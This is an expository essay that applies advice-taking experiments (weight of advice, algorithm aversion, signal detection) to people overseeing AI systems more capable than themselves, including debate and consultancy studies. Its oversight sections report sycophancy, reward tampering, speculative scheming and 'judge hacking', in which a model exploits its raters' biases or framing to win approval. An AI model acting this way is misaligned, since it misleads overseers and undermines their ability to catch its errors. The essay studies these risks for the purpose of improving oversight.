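# What Advice-Taking Experiments Predict About Humans Overseeing More Capable AI Advisors

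## The overseer as judge and the AI system as advisor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence often consists of a person reading an AI system's answer and approving or rejecting it, sometimes while knowing less about the question than the system does. Psychologists studied a similar situation long before language models existed. In their experiments, a person gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The results can help predict how well people will supervise AI systems that outperform them.

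Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe fluconazole, a common treatment for fungal infections, to a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. An AI system answers that the patient can take both at the usual doses, and supports this with several paragraphs on how the body breaks down each drug. A reviewer with no training in pharmacology must approve or reject the answer. The answer is wrong because fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, and the patient could bleed. A pharmacist would probably spot the mistake at once. The reviewer has only a hunch and the system's reasoning to go on, and the reasoning for a correct answer would have looked much the same to her.

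Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe the general form of her problem, in which a large language model supplies an argument that the user could not have produced and the user has to decide whether to accept its conclusion. Asking the system to explain itself is of limited help, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the system reached its answer. The user can check the content instead, which is easier for some claims than for others. An organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts can pick one of its requirements at random and compare it with the records. If the schedule has J requirements and at least one fails, the check exposes a failure with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the system's argument. The warfarin answer has no such list of requirements, so the reviewer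 has to rely on judgement.

AI developers depend on judgements like hers at several stages. Many train their systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the system produce more of the kind they preferred. Before releasing a system, developers also need people's judgements to find out how often it is wrong. After release, a doctor, lawyer or programmer may have to approve individual answers before anyone acts on them.

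Mistakenly approving an answer during training pushes the system toward more answers of the same kind. If raters approve wrong answers because they like them, for example, the system can learn sycophancy, such as telling users what they want to hear. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point to work by Denison and colleagues in which language models generalised from sycophancy to reward tampering, in which a model alters the procedure that scores it. They also raise the more speculative hypothesis that more powerful systems could go on to scheming, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later.

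Better raters are hard to find, and hiring them stops being a solution once no expert is better than the system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, labels from other AI systems can be brittle, and the people available may be less capable than the system they supervise. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Kenton and colleagues define it in terms of training, as a search for procedures that use AI's own growing abilities to help humans keep giving accurate feedback. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it more broadly, as the question of whether an overseer with substantially fewer resources can evaluate and steer a stronger system. By this definition, a method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under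 review.

### The judge-advisor experiment

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) gave the psychological experiment on advice-taking its standard form. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) recounts that earlier research on group decisions mostly studied equal partners, while research on individual decisions left out interaction with other people. Neither tradition fitted a case like a client consulting a lawyer, in which the client decides and carries the responsibility while the lawyer contributes an opinion.

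Sniezek and Buckley's design separates the judge, who makes the final decision, from the advisor, who gives an opinion. The judge first answers alone, then sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may repeat the first, adopt the advice or fall somewhere between the two. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether a judge whose final answer matches the advice followed the advisor or already agreed.

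*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes an experiment in which a student at a computer is asked what year the Suez Canal first opened. She types 1905, along with low and high estimates that she thinks have a 95% chance of enclosing the right year. She does the same for fourteen other events from the last 300 years, and only then learns that all fifteen questions will be repeated. When the Suez question returns, the screen shows her estimate of 1905 and, below it, the best estimate of "advisor K", which is 1830. She then has to enter a final estimate.

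Suppose she enters 1890. She has moved 15 of the 75 years between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice, the share of that distance that a judge moves, is 0.2. The canal opened in 1869. Her first estimate was 36 years too late and the advisor's was 39 years too early, so averaging the two estimates would have brought her within two years of the correct date, but she can't tell this from anything on the screen.

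Yaniv ran this procedure with 30 undergraduates. For each question, the computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates that people had given in an earlier study, and a new letter, such as K, marked each new advisor. To give the students a reason to use the advice well, Yaniv paid them one Israeli shekel (about 30 US cents at the time) for each final estimate with a smaller-than-average error, up to 15 shekels. The students never saw the correct dates.

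Other experiments use the same sequence with different material. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), judges estimated the distances between European capitals. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) distinguishes these judgement tasks, where the judge estimates a quantity, from choice tasks, where the judge picks one of several options. In a choice task the judge can't move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers usually count how often the final choice matches it. Many also ask how confident the judge is before and after receiving it, which recovers some of the lost detail about how much the advice influenced the judge.

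The advisor can also be an AI system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. To show whether they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

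### From the laboratory to oversight

Each part of the experiment has a counterpart in the work of someone who oversees an AI system.

| In the experiment | In oversight |
|---|---|
| The judge | The overseer who approves or rejects |
| The advisor, a fellow student in Yaniv's study | The AI system |
| The question, such as a date or a distance | The question or task that a user gave the system |
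| The judge's first estimate | What the overseer would have answered alone |
| The advice, often a bare number | The system's answer, usually with reasons |
| The final estimate | Approval or rejection |
| A small bonus for accuracy | Wages, professional liability, concern for the patient |

Some rows of the table match real oversight more closely than others. An overseer often has no first estimate, because she reads the system's answer before forming her own view. The judge in the laboratory has committed to a number before seeing the advice and may feel some pull to defend it.

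The final decision also differs. Yaniv's student could benefit from a compromise between two wrong dates, but the reviewer of the warfarin answer has to approve or reject it. The advice matters only if it shifts her confidence enough to change her decision, so choice tasks are the closer model. Findings about numerical estimates are less directly relevant to oversight, but they show how much weight people give to someone else's opinion.

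The typical laboratory study also lacks much of the context of a job. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. In the experimental studies, participants usually decide within minutes, as private individuals with no position in an organisation. Judge and advisor are anonymous to each other and share neither a past nor a future, and the result affects little beyond a payment at the end. An overseer may review hundreds of answers from the same system and be accountable to an employer for each of them. Schultze and colleagues came closer to this by giving some participants the same advisor on every trial and others a new one each time. The experiments do match oversight well in one respect, since most participants have no say in whether they receive advice, just as a reviewer does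 not choose whether the AI system answers.

Oversight also changes the judge's problem. The advisor has more knowledge than the judge, the right answer may never become known, and the advisor's goals may not include the judge being right.

Yaniv's student participants received estimates from people much like themselves, so on average neither side was more likely to be right. Kämmer and colleagues note that researchers often compare final estimates with a benchmark such as equal weighting, which makes sense between peers but much less sense when the advisor is an AI system that answers 95 of 100 medical questions correctly. A reviewer who approves all 100 answers makes 95 correct decisions but stops none of the five errors. A more sceptical reviewer who rejects four of the errors and ten correct answers makes only 89 correct decisions. The hospital may still prefer the sceptic if a dangerous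 prescription does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. Overall accuracy, the usual measure in advice research, counts both mistakes equally, so it doesn't show how well an overseer is doing the job.

The students never learned the right dates, but Yaniv knew them and used them to calculate the bonuses. In oversight, there may be no known right answer. A patient may take both drugs and come to no harm, and a dispute may settle before any court rules on the legal argument that an AI system supplied. The overseer then has little chance to learn which kinds of answer to distrust, and her employer cannot pay her for being right. Researchers who test oversight methods avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they already know. Kenton and colleagues took theirs from existing question sets. They put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding a source text that the advisor could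 read, or by choosing a judge less capable than the advisor. Their judges were language models standing in for people.

Most experiments leave out the advisor's motives. Sniezek and Buckley wanted research to "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations" (quoted in Chang), but in much of the work that followed, no advisor took part. Treffenstädt observes that the advisor in many studies is only a series of numbers, generated by computer or taken from earlier experiments. In 2004, Sniezek and colleagues objected that an advisor who is not part of the experiment cannot try to influence the judge. The people behind advisor K had given their best estimates and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

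Training on human approval rewards an AI system for answers that raters find convincing, whether or not they are correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call it "judge hacking" when an AI system learns to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the people who judge it. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the framing of even true evidence can steer an overseer toward a chosen interpretation or influence her later judgements.

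### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

Researchers on scalable oversight use their own experimental procedures, but they also use the term "judge" for the person or model that makes the decision. In consultancy, one AI system argues to the judge for an answer assigned by the experimenter. In the usual design, the assigned answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge.

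In consultancy, the consultant is assigned an answer to defend without regard to whether it is correct, so its recommendation carries no information, and a judge who accepted every recommendation would be right half the time. The judge can rely only on the quality of the argument and the consultant's replies to questions. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a simulation of the worst case for training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI system. Zhang and colleagues liken the ordinary user, who must accept or reject one model's answer, to the judge in a consultancy. Since a deployed system normally chooses its own answer, the open version is the closer match, and it is the one that resembles the warfarin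 case. Debate gives the judge a second advisor with a reason to attack the first one's answer.

Carro and colleagues ran a debate experiment that followed the same sequence as Yaniv's. Non-expert human judges first chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words, before choosing and rating their confidence again. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic and half with a correct one, so the experiment could detect whether a debate led people toward the truth or away from it.

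## How much weight people give to advice

In the Suez Canal example, the judge's weight of advice was 0.2. The general formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge thinks two cities are 800 kilometres apart, an advisor says 900, and the judge settles on 848. Her estimate has moved 48 of the 100 kilometres towards the advisor's, so her weight of advice is 0.48. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 800 and 1 if she switched to 900.

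Some answers don't fit this scale. If judge and advisor start with the same number, the formula divides by zero and researchers leave the trial out. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. Both are uncommon. In Yaniv's experiment with historical dates, over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. Most researchers change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out that this makes people look slightly more receptive than they are, because a judge who moved away from the advice counts as one who ignored it.

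### The best weight

Giving advice a low weight is a mistake only if a higher weight would have made the final estimate more accurate. Egocentric discounting means that people give their own estimates more weight than is justified by how accurate those estimates are compared with the advice, so measuring it requires knowing the best weight.

Call the judge's typical error J and the advisor's A. Typical error here means the square root of the average squared error, so J² and A² are the two error variances. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error of her final estimate is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

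final error variance = (1 − w)²J² + w²A²

A third term, for the product of the two errors, averages out to zero if the errors are independent and neither person tends to guess too high or too low. The variance is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − w)J² + 2wA², equals zero. Solving for w gives

best weight = J² / (J² + A²)

or the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same formula by asking which true value would make the two estimates most likely.

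When judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, whatever the size of their errors. If the judge is typically off by 30 kilometres and the advisor by 10, the best weight is 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9. The table gives the judge's typical final error at several weights, for an equally accurate advisor and for the more accurate one.

| Weight of advice | Final error, advisor typically off by 30 km | Final error, advisor typically off by 10 km |
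|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.27 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| 0.39 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.48 | 21.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.75 | 23.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 27.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

A judge who gives the better advisor a weight of 0.48 treats the advisor as roughly her equal. The advice still cuts her error substantially, from 30 to 16.3. But copying the advisor would have cut it to 10, and using the best weight would have cut it to 9.5, so her error is about 70% larger than it needed to be.

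The exact weight matters much less when the advisor and the person advised are equally capable. Moving from 0.27 to 0.48 reduces the error only from 23.3 to 21.2. Yaniv found a similar pattern. His students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, when the best weight, calculated from the true dates, was 0.44. The advice still cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and raising every weight by 0.17 would have improved accuracy by only another 3–6%. The loss from discounting advice grows as the advisor becomes more capable than the person advised.

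In practice a judge has to guess how good the advisor is. Suppose her typical error is 30 and the advisor's is 10, but she overrates herself and thinks the ratio of their error variances is three times more favourable to her than it is. She would then give the advice a weight of 0.75, and her error would be 10.6 instead of 9.5. She would have to misjudge the ratio almost tenfold to give the advice a weight of 0.48. Bednarik and Schultze also compare weighting with two simpler rules. Averaging beats keeping one's own estimate unless the advisor's error variance is more than three times the judge's. Copying the advice beats averaging once the judge's error variance is more than three times the advisor's.

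All of this assumes independent errors. Two people who learned geography from the same faulty map will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and then the judge's own estimate has less to add. If r is the correlation between the errors, the best weight becomes

(J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

For equally accurate people the best weight is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the typical error by 13% instead of 29%. If the judge's typical error is 30 and the advisor's is 10, a correlation of one third is enough to raise the best weight from 0.9 to 1, which makes the judge's own estimate useless. Soll and Larrick (2009), whose model Bednarik and Schultze build on, likewise found that a shared bias strengthens the case for picking the better estimate over averaging. Shared errors also make it harder for an overseer to catch mistakes, because if she and the AI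 system share a misconception, the system's wrong answer will look right to her.

### What judges do

In an early study by Harvey and Fischer (1997), people learning to predict an outcome from cues moved about 20–30% of the way toward an advisor's estimates, according to Yaniv. Yaniv's own 30 students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, which is in the same range, and 28 of them averaged below 0.5. Poor advice doesn't explain this discounting, because the advisors' average error of 49.6 years was slightly lower than the students' own.

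Bailey and colleagues combined 346 average weights from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants in all. The overall mean was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The averages varied widely, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error. By the paper's variance estimates, the underlying weights had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an experiment with a mean of 0.2 or 0.6 would not be unusual.

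The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. Judges moved 32% of the way toward advice from people whose descriptions suggested low quality, such as novices, 37% toward advice from people with a neutral description, and 48% toward advice from people whose descriptions suggested high quality, such as experts. The difference between low and neutral is uncertain, because it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance in the paper's regression (p = 0.037), and the paper's discussion treats the two groups as no different. People apparently give advice from someone they know nothing about roughly as much weight as advice from a known novice.

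Whether a 48% weight on an expert's advice is too low depends on how much more accurate the expert is than the judge. If a judge believes that an expert's typical error is half her own, the best weight is 80%. Few experiments give participants such precise information, and a label like "expert" could mean a small advantage or a very large one.

In the combined analysis, perceived quality was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. The advisor's actual accuracy also predicted that weight when tested alone, but Bailey and colleagues concluded that it had no independent effect. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the effects and so left it out of the combined model. The meta-analysis shows that a description can change how much weight people give to advice, but it can't show how well they notice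 good advice when nobody has told them it is good.

The true averages may also be lower than the published ones, so people may discount advice somewhat more than 0.39 suggests. Egger's test, a common check for publication bias, found that smaller studies gave systematically different results from larger ones (p = 0.012). Trim-and-fill, another check, estimated that eight studies with low weights were missing. When applied to each kind of advisor separately, trim-and-fill lowered the averages to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41, although Egger's test found no significant bias within any of the three groups.

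### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation for discounting is that judges know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. A judge who chose 1905 for the Suez Canal knows why, perhaps because she remembers a photograph or a date from school, but all she gets from advisor K is a number. If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, their own will usually get more weight. People who know more should then discount advice more, because they have more evidence of their own. Yaniv's results fit this, as the more accurate half of his students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33. He thinks vanity is a weaker explanation, since a general wish to feel superior wouldn't make people discount advice more when they know more. His students also had little reason to defend an earlier answer, because they worked in private and nobody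 asked them to justify anything.

Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, object that discounting persists in novel situations, where the judge has hardly more evidence for her own view than for the advisor's. They also doubt the anchoring explanation, which holds that people start from their first estimate and adjust too little. Judges still discount advice that they receive before seeing the question, when they have no first estimate to anchor on. Anchoring alone also doesn't easily explain why some people adopt the advice in full.

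Their own proposal is that people are too confident in themselves and have little trust in an advisor they know nothing about. In their first study, 50 participants estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass, saw advice that was always within 20% of the truth, and gave it an average weight of 0.24. Ratings of confidence and trust together accounted for about half of the differences in weight between participants. But participants rated their trust only after giving their final estimates, and people who have just followed someone's advice may rate it as trustworthy for that reason, which weakens this evidence.

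In one of the other two studies, blurring the photographs made participants less confident and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45. In the other, attributing the advice to a trained advisor instead of an untrained one raised the weight from 0.20 to 0.51. The trained advisor's numbers were also better and closer to the participants' first estimates, so the label may not explain the whole increase. However, the difference remained after Wang and Du adjusted for how far the advice was from the first estimates.

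These explanations are compatible, and they lead to a similar prediction about AI systems. An overseer who starts from the system's answer has no estimate of her own to anchor on and few reasons of her own, but she can read the system's reasons. If access to reasons is a large part of why people discount advice, she should discount it much less than Yaniv's students did. She should also discount it less when the question is hard, which is when she is least able to check the answer.

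Bailey and colleagues found a related effect of uncertainty. When participants had no information about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as a distance, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as the future price of a stock. Bailey and colleagues detected no effect of age, gender or how individualistic the participants' country was, though few of the studies included children or older people.

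How the distance between advice and a person's own estimate affects the weight she gives it is less settled. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave students advice that was near, moderately far from or very far from their first estimates. Students who knew more about the dates gave less weight to more distant advice (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17), while those who knew less showed no clear decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes one later study in which distant advice received more weight and another in which distance made no difference. Distant advice can make a person doubt the advisor or herself, probably depending on how sure she was to begin with.

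### People who ignore or adopt advice

An average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice each time, or from someone who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it completely on the other 30%. Soll and Larrick plotted the individual weights and found three peaks, at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Bednarik and Schultze's four experiments, people chose either their own estimate or the advisor's close to half of the time and averaged the two only about 20% of the time. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower and 22% were 0.7 or higher, leaving 20% in between.

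Newer evidence gives compromise a larger role. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 responses from 49 studies with a model that separates whether a judge declines, adopts or compromises from how far she moves if she compromises. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed widely, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportion of blue and orange in a display, then revise their answers after a machine's recommendation. Each person completed enough trials to be analysed separately, and a simple averaging rule described the participants best.

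Two judges who give advice the same average weight can differ greatly in accuracy. In the example with typical errors of 30 and 10 kilometres, a judge who always gives the advice a weight of 0.48 has a typical error of 16.3 kilometres. One who adopts the advice on a random 48% of questions and ignores it on the rest has a typical error of 22.7 kilometres. If she could tell when the advisor was more accurate, switching could instead make her more accurate than the steady judge. These differences can't be seen in the average weight, which is a real limitation when applying the numbers to oversight. A reviewer who must approve or reject each answer can only adopt or decline it, so her accuracy depends on which answers she adopts.

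### Advice from algorithms

Psychologists had compared people with statistical formulas for decades before language models existed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than people did. Yet people often preferred a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that this was because people had seen the formula make mistakes.

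In their first study, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done as students. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate those were. A second group saw a statistical model's results instead, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth.

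The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. Even so, people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when the alternative was another person's forecasts rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake, and called this algorithm aversion.

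Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite effect when they gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below his actual weight. Half of them read that the advice came from other people, and half that it came from an algorithm. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.45, and three other tests gave similar results.

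| Task in the experiments by Logg and colleagues | Weight with a human label | Weight with an algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a person's weight, new participants | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

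The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm err, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, which had not seen it err either, people chose the model more often than the human. The measures also differ, since moving part of the way toward an algorithm's estimate is a smaller commitment than staking all of one's pay on it. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had participants choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

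Even when people showed algorithm appreciation, they moved at most halfway toward the advice. Participants in the first photograph experiment moved 45% of the way toward a nearly perfect estimate. They still discounted it, but less than they discounted the same number from other people.

### Weights for AI advisors

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave to AI and human advice in a forecasting game. Sixty-nine participants in a university course acted as city managers and predicted figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After a first forecast, they saw a recommendation from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. On average, they gave the city's system a weight of 0.38, the personal assistant 0.41 and the human expert 0.44. These weights are close to the 0.39 in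 Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of mostly older experiments.

Liu and Sinchaisri also used the same rounds to calculate the single weight for each advisor that best fitted all the participants' revisions together. This method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. The weight was 0.65 for the city's AI system and 0.55 for each of the other two advisors. These higher figures suggest that people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own view, the opposite of what Yaniv found among his better-informed students. Although the city's AI system ranks first on this measure after ranking last on the earlier one, the study gives no good reason to think that people trusted any of the three advisors more than the others, because the confidence intervals for the pooled weights overlap heavily and each advisor appeared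 with different tasks in a fixed order.

When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave their own forecasts a weight of only 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the personal assistant. A second AI opinion could therefore lead an overseer to rely less on her own judgment, even if she doesn't give either system much weight individually.

The researchers fixed the numbers beforehand and attached the labels themselves, so no AI system produced any of this advice. That keeps the comparison clean but leaves out almost everything a language model does to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments generally confined AI advice to formats such as a yes-or-no signal or a fixed explanation. In an open conversation, people could learn more about how competent the system is, or its rhetoric could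 win them over.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision live with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. But average donations did not differ statistically significantly between any of the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

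High ratings for an advisor are thus a poor guide to its influence. The donation study is a weak test of influence on factual questions, though, because there was no correct way to split the money. The chatbot also mostly agreed with what people already wanted, which left little room for its advice to change their decisions. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

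### Wrong advice gets weight too

Discounting all advice evenly can limit the harm from an advisor who means to mislead, but it reduces the benefit of correct advice in the same proportion. People who move only 40% of the way toward an AI system's answers get 40% of the benefit when the answers are right, and still move toward them when they are wrong. Suppose a judge moves halfway toward any advice, her first estimate of a distance is 800 kilometres, and the true distance is 820. Correct advice takes her to 810 and halves her error. If the advisor says 900, she ends up at 850, further from the truth than her first estimate.

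In Yaniv's third experiment, students discounted misleading advice only slightly more than helpful advice. The computer added or subtracted a fixed number of years from each student's first estimate, so that half of the advice pointed toward the true date and half pointed away from it. Averaged over the different distances and levels of knowledge, the students gave the helpful advice a weight of 0.34 and the misleading advice 0.28. The advice as a whole reduced their average error only slightly, from 65.6 years to 63.4.

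In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants to be right made them override an AI system's advice more often and give more correct answers. It also made them more willing to admit that they didn't know, though still less willing than people who had received no advice.

When a reviewer can only approve or reject an answer, a moderate weight on advice can be as dangerous as a high one. Suppose the reviewer of the warfarin answer initially puts the chance that the two drugs are safe together at 40%, and approves whatever she considers more likely right than wrong. The AI system presents its answer as certain. A weight of 0.5 moves her halfway to certainty, to 70%, and a weight of 0.39 moves her to 63%. Even a weight of 0.2, lower than the average in almost any of these experiments, moves her to 52%. She approves the prescription in all three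 cases.

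## Telling right advice from wrong advice

An overseer is useful only if she accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and her weight of advice doesn't measure whether she does. The reviewer would have approved the wrong warfarin answer at any ordinary weight of advice, and she would also have approved a correct answer that the system presented with the same certainty.

People often use "trust" to mean either that a judge accepts most advice or that she accepts the right advice. The word also describes an attitude, which may not match what the judge does. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a judge can follow a system she doesn't trust, for example because she is short of time. They use "reliance" for the behaviour alone.

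### Two overseers with the same acceptance rate

A judge's catch rate, c, is the share of wrong advice she rejects. Her wrongful rejection rate, f, is the share of right advice she rejects. Discrimination is how well she separates right advice from wrong, so a judge who rejects both at the same rate has none.

Suppose an AI system answers two-option questions and is right 80% of the time. Anna and Ben each review 100 of its answers, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20.

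| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 5% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |

An employer who tracked only how often Anna and Ben accept answers would see no difference. Yet Anna gets 12 more decisions right than the system would have alone, and Ben gets 12 fewer. Ben would have done just as well by rejecting every fifth answer unread. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how wide this gap can be. If an advisor is right 70% of the time and a judge accepts 70% of its advice, her final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If she couldn't tell right advice from wrong, it would be 58% on average.

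Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each part its own number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight, with the system's inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal. A judge's sensitivity is

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Anna's sensitivity is about 2.5 and Ben's is 0. A separate number, the criterion, describes how suspicious an answer has to look before the judge rejects it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and lists poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons why overseers miss the clues they need.

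A judge can catch more errors without any skill by becoming more suspicious, and she catches all of them if she rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore warns that a test of checking ability rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch. It recommends including statements that are surprising but true, and counting it as a mistake when someone changes them.

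### The break-even rule

On a two-option question, rejecting the advice means choosing the other option. The judge is then right whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If the advisor is right with probability p,

accuracy of the pair = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The advisor alone would score p. Subtracting that leaves (1 − p)c − pf, which is the share of errors that the judge corrects minus the share that she introduces. The pair beats the advisor only if this is positive, or

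c / f > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the advisor gives for each wrong one. At 75% accuracy it is 3, so the judge must reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. The table shows how quickly the required ratio grows as the advisor becomes more accurate.

| Advisor's accuracy | Ratio that c/f must exceed | Limit on f if the judge catches half the errors | Limit on f if she catches them all |
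|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Anna's ratio is 16, which is more than enough for an advisor that is right 80% of the time. If the advisor improved to 95% and she kept the same two rates, the pair would score 94.25%, slightly less than the advisor alone, because she would have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

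She could reject only the answers that look most suspicious. In the standard version of signal detection theory, a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones at all can meet the required ratio this way, but her gain shrinks as the advisor becomes more accurate. A judge with a sensitivity of 2 and a perfectly chosen threshold would add 12.3 percentage points to the accuracy of a 75% accurate advisor, 1.0 point at 95%, and 0.05 points at 99%. To gain those 0.05 points, she would have to reject only about one right answer in 2,000, and she would catch only a tenth of the errors. It's hard to see how anyone could learn to set a threshold that precisely.

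Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit. A judge who accepts less than 80% of the answers of a 90% accurate advisor will always do worse than the advisor, even if every answer she accepts is right. By the same formula, a judge with a 99% accurate advisor must accept at least 98% of its answers to match it.

The judge's sensitivity may also fall as the advisor improves, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build AI systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, who then become the systems' overseers.

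The required ratio is higher for questions with more than two options, because a judge who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. If she finds it for only half of the errors she catches, the ratio doubles, to 38 for a 95% accurate advisor.

### When some errors cost more than others

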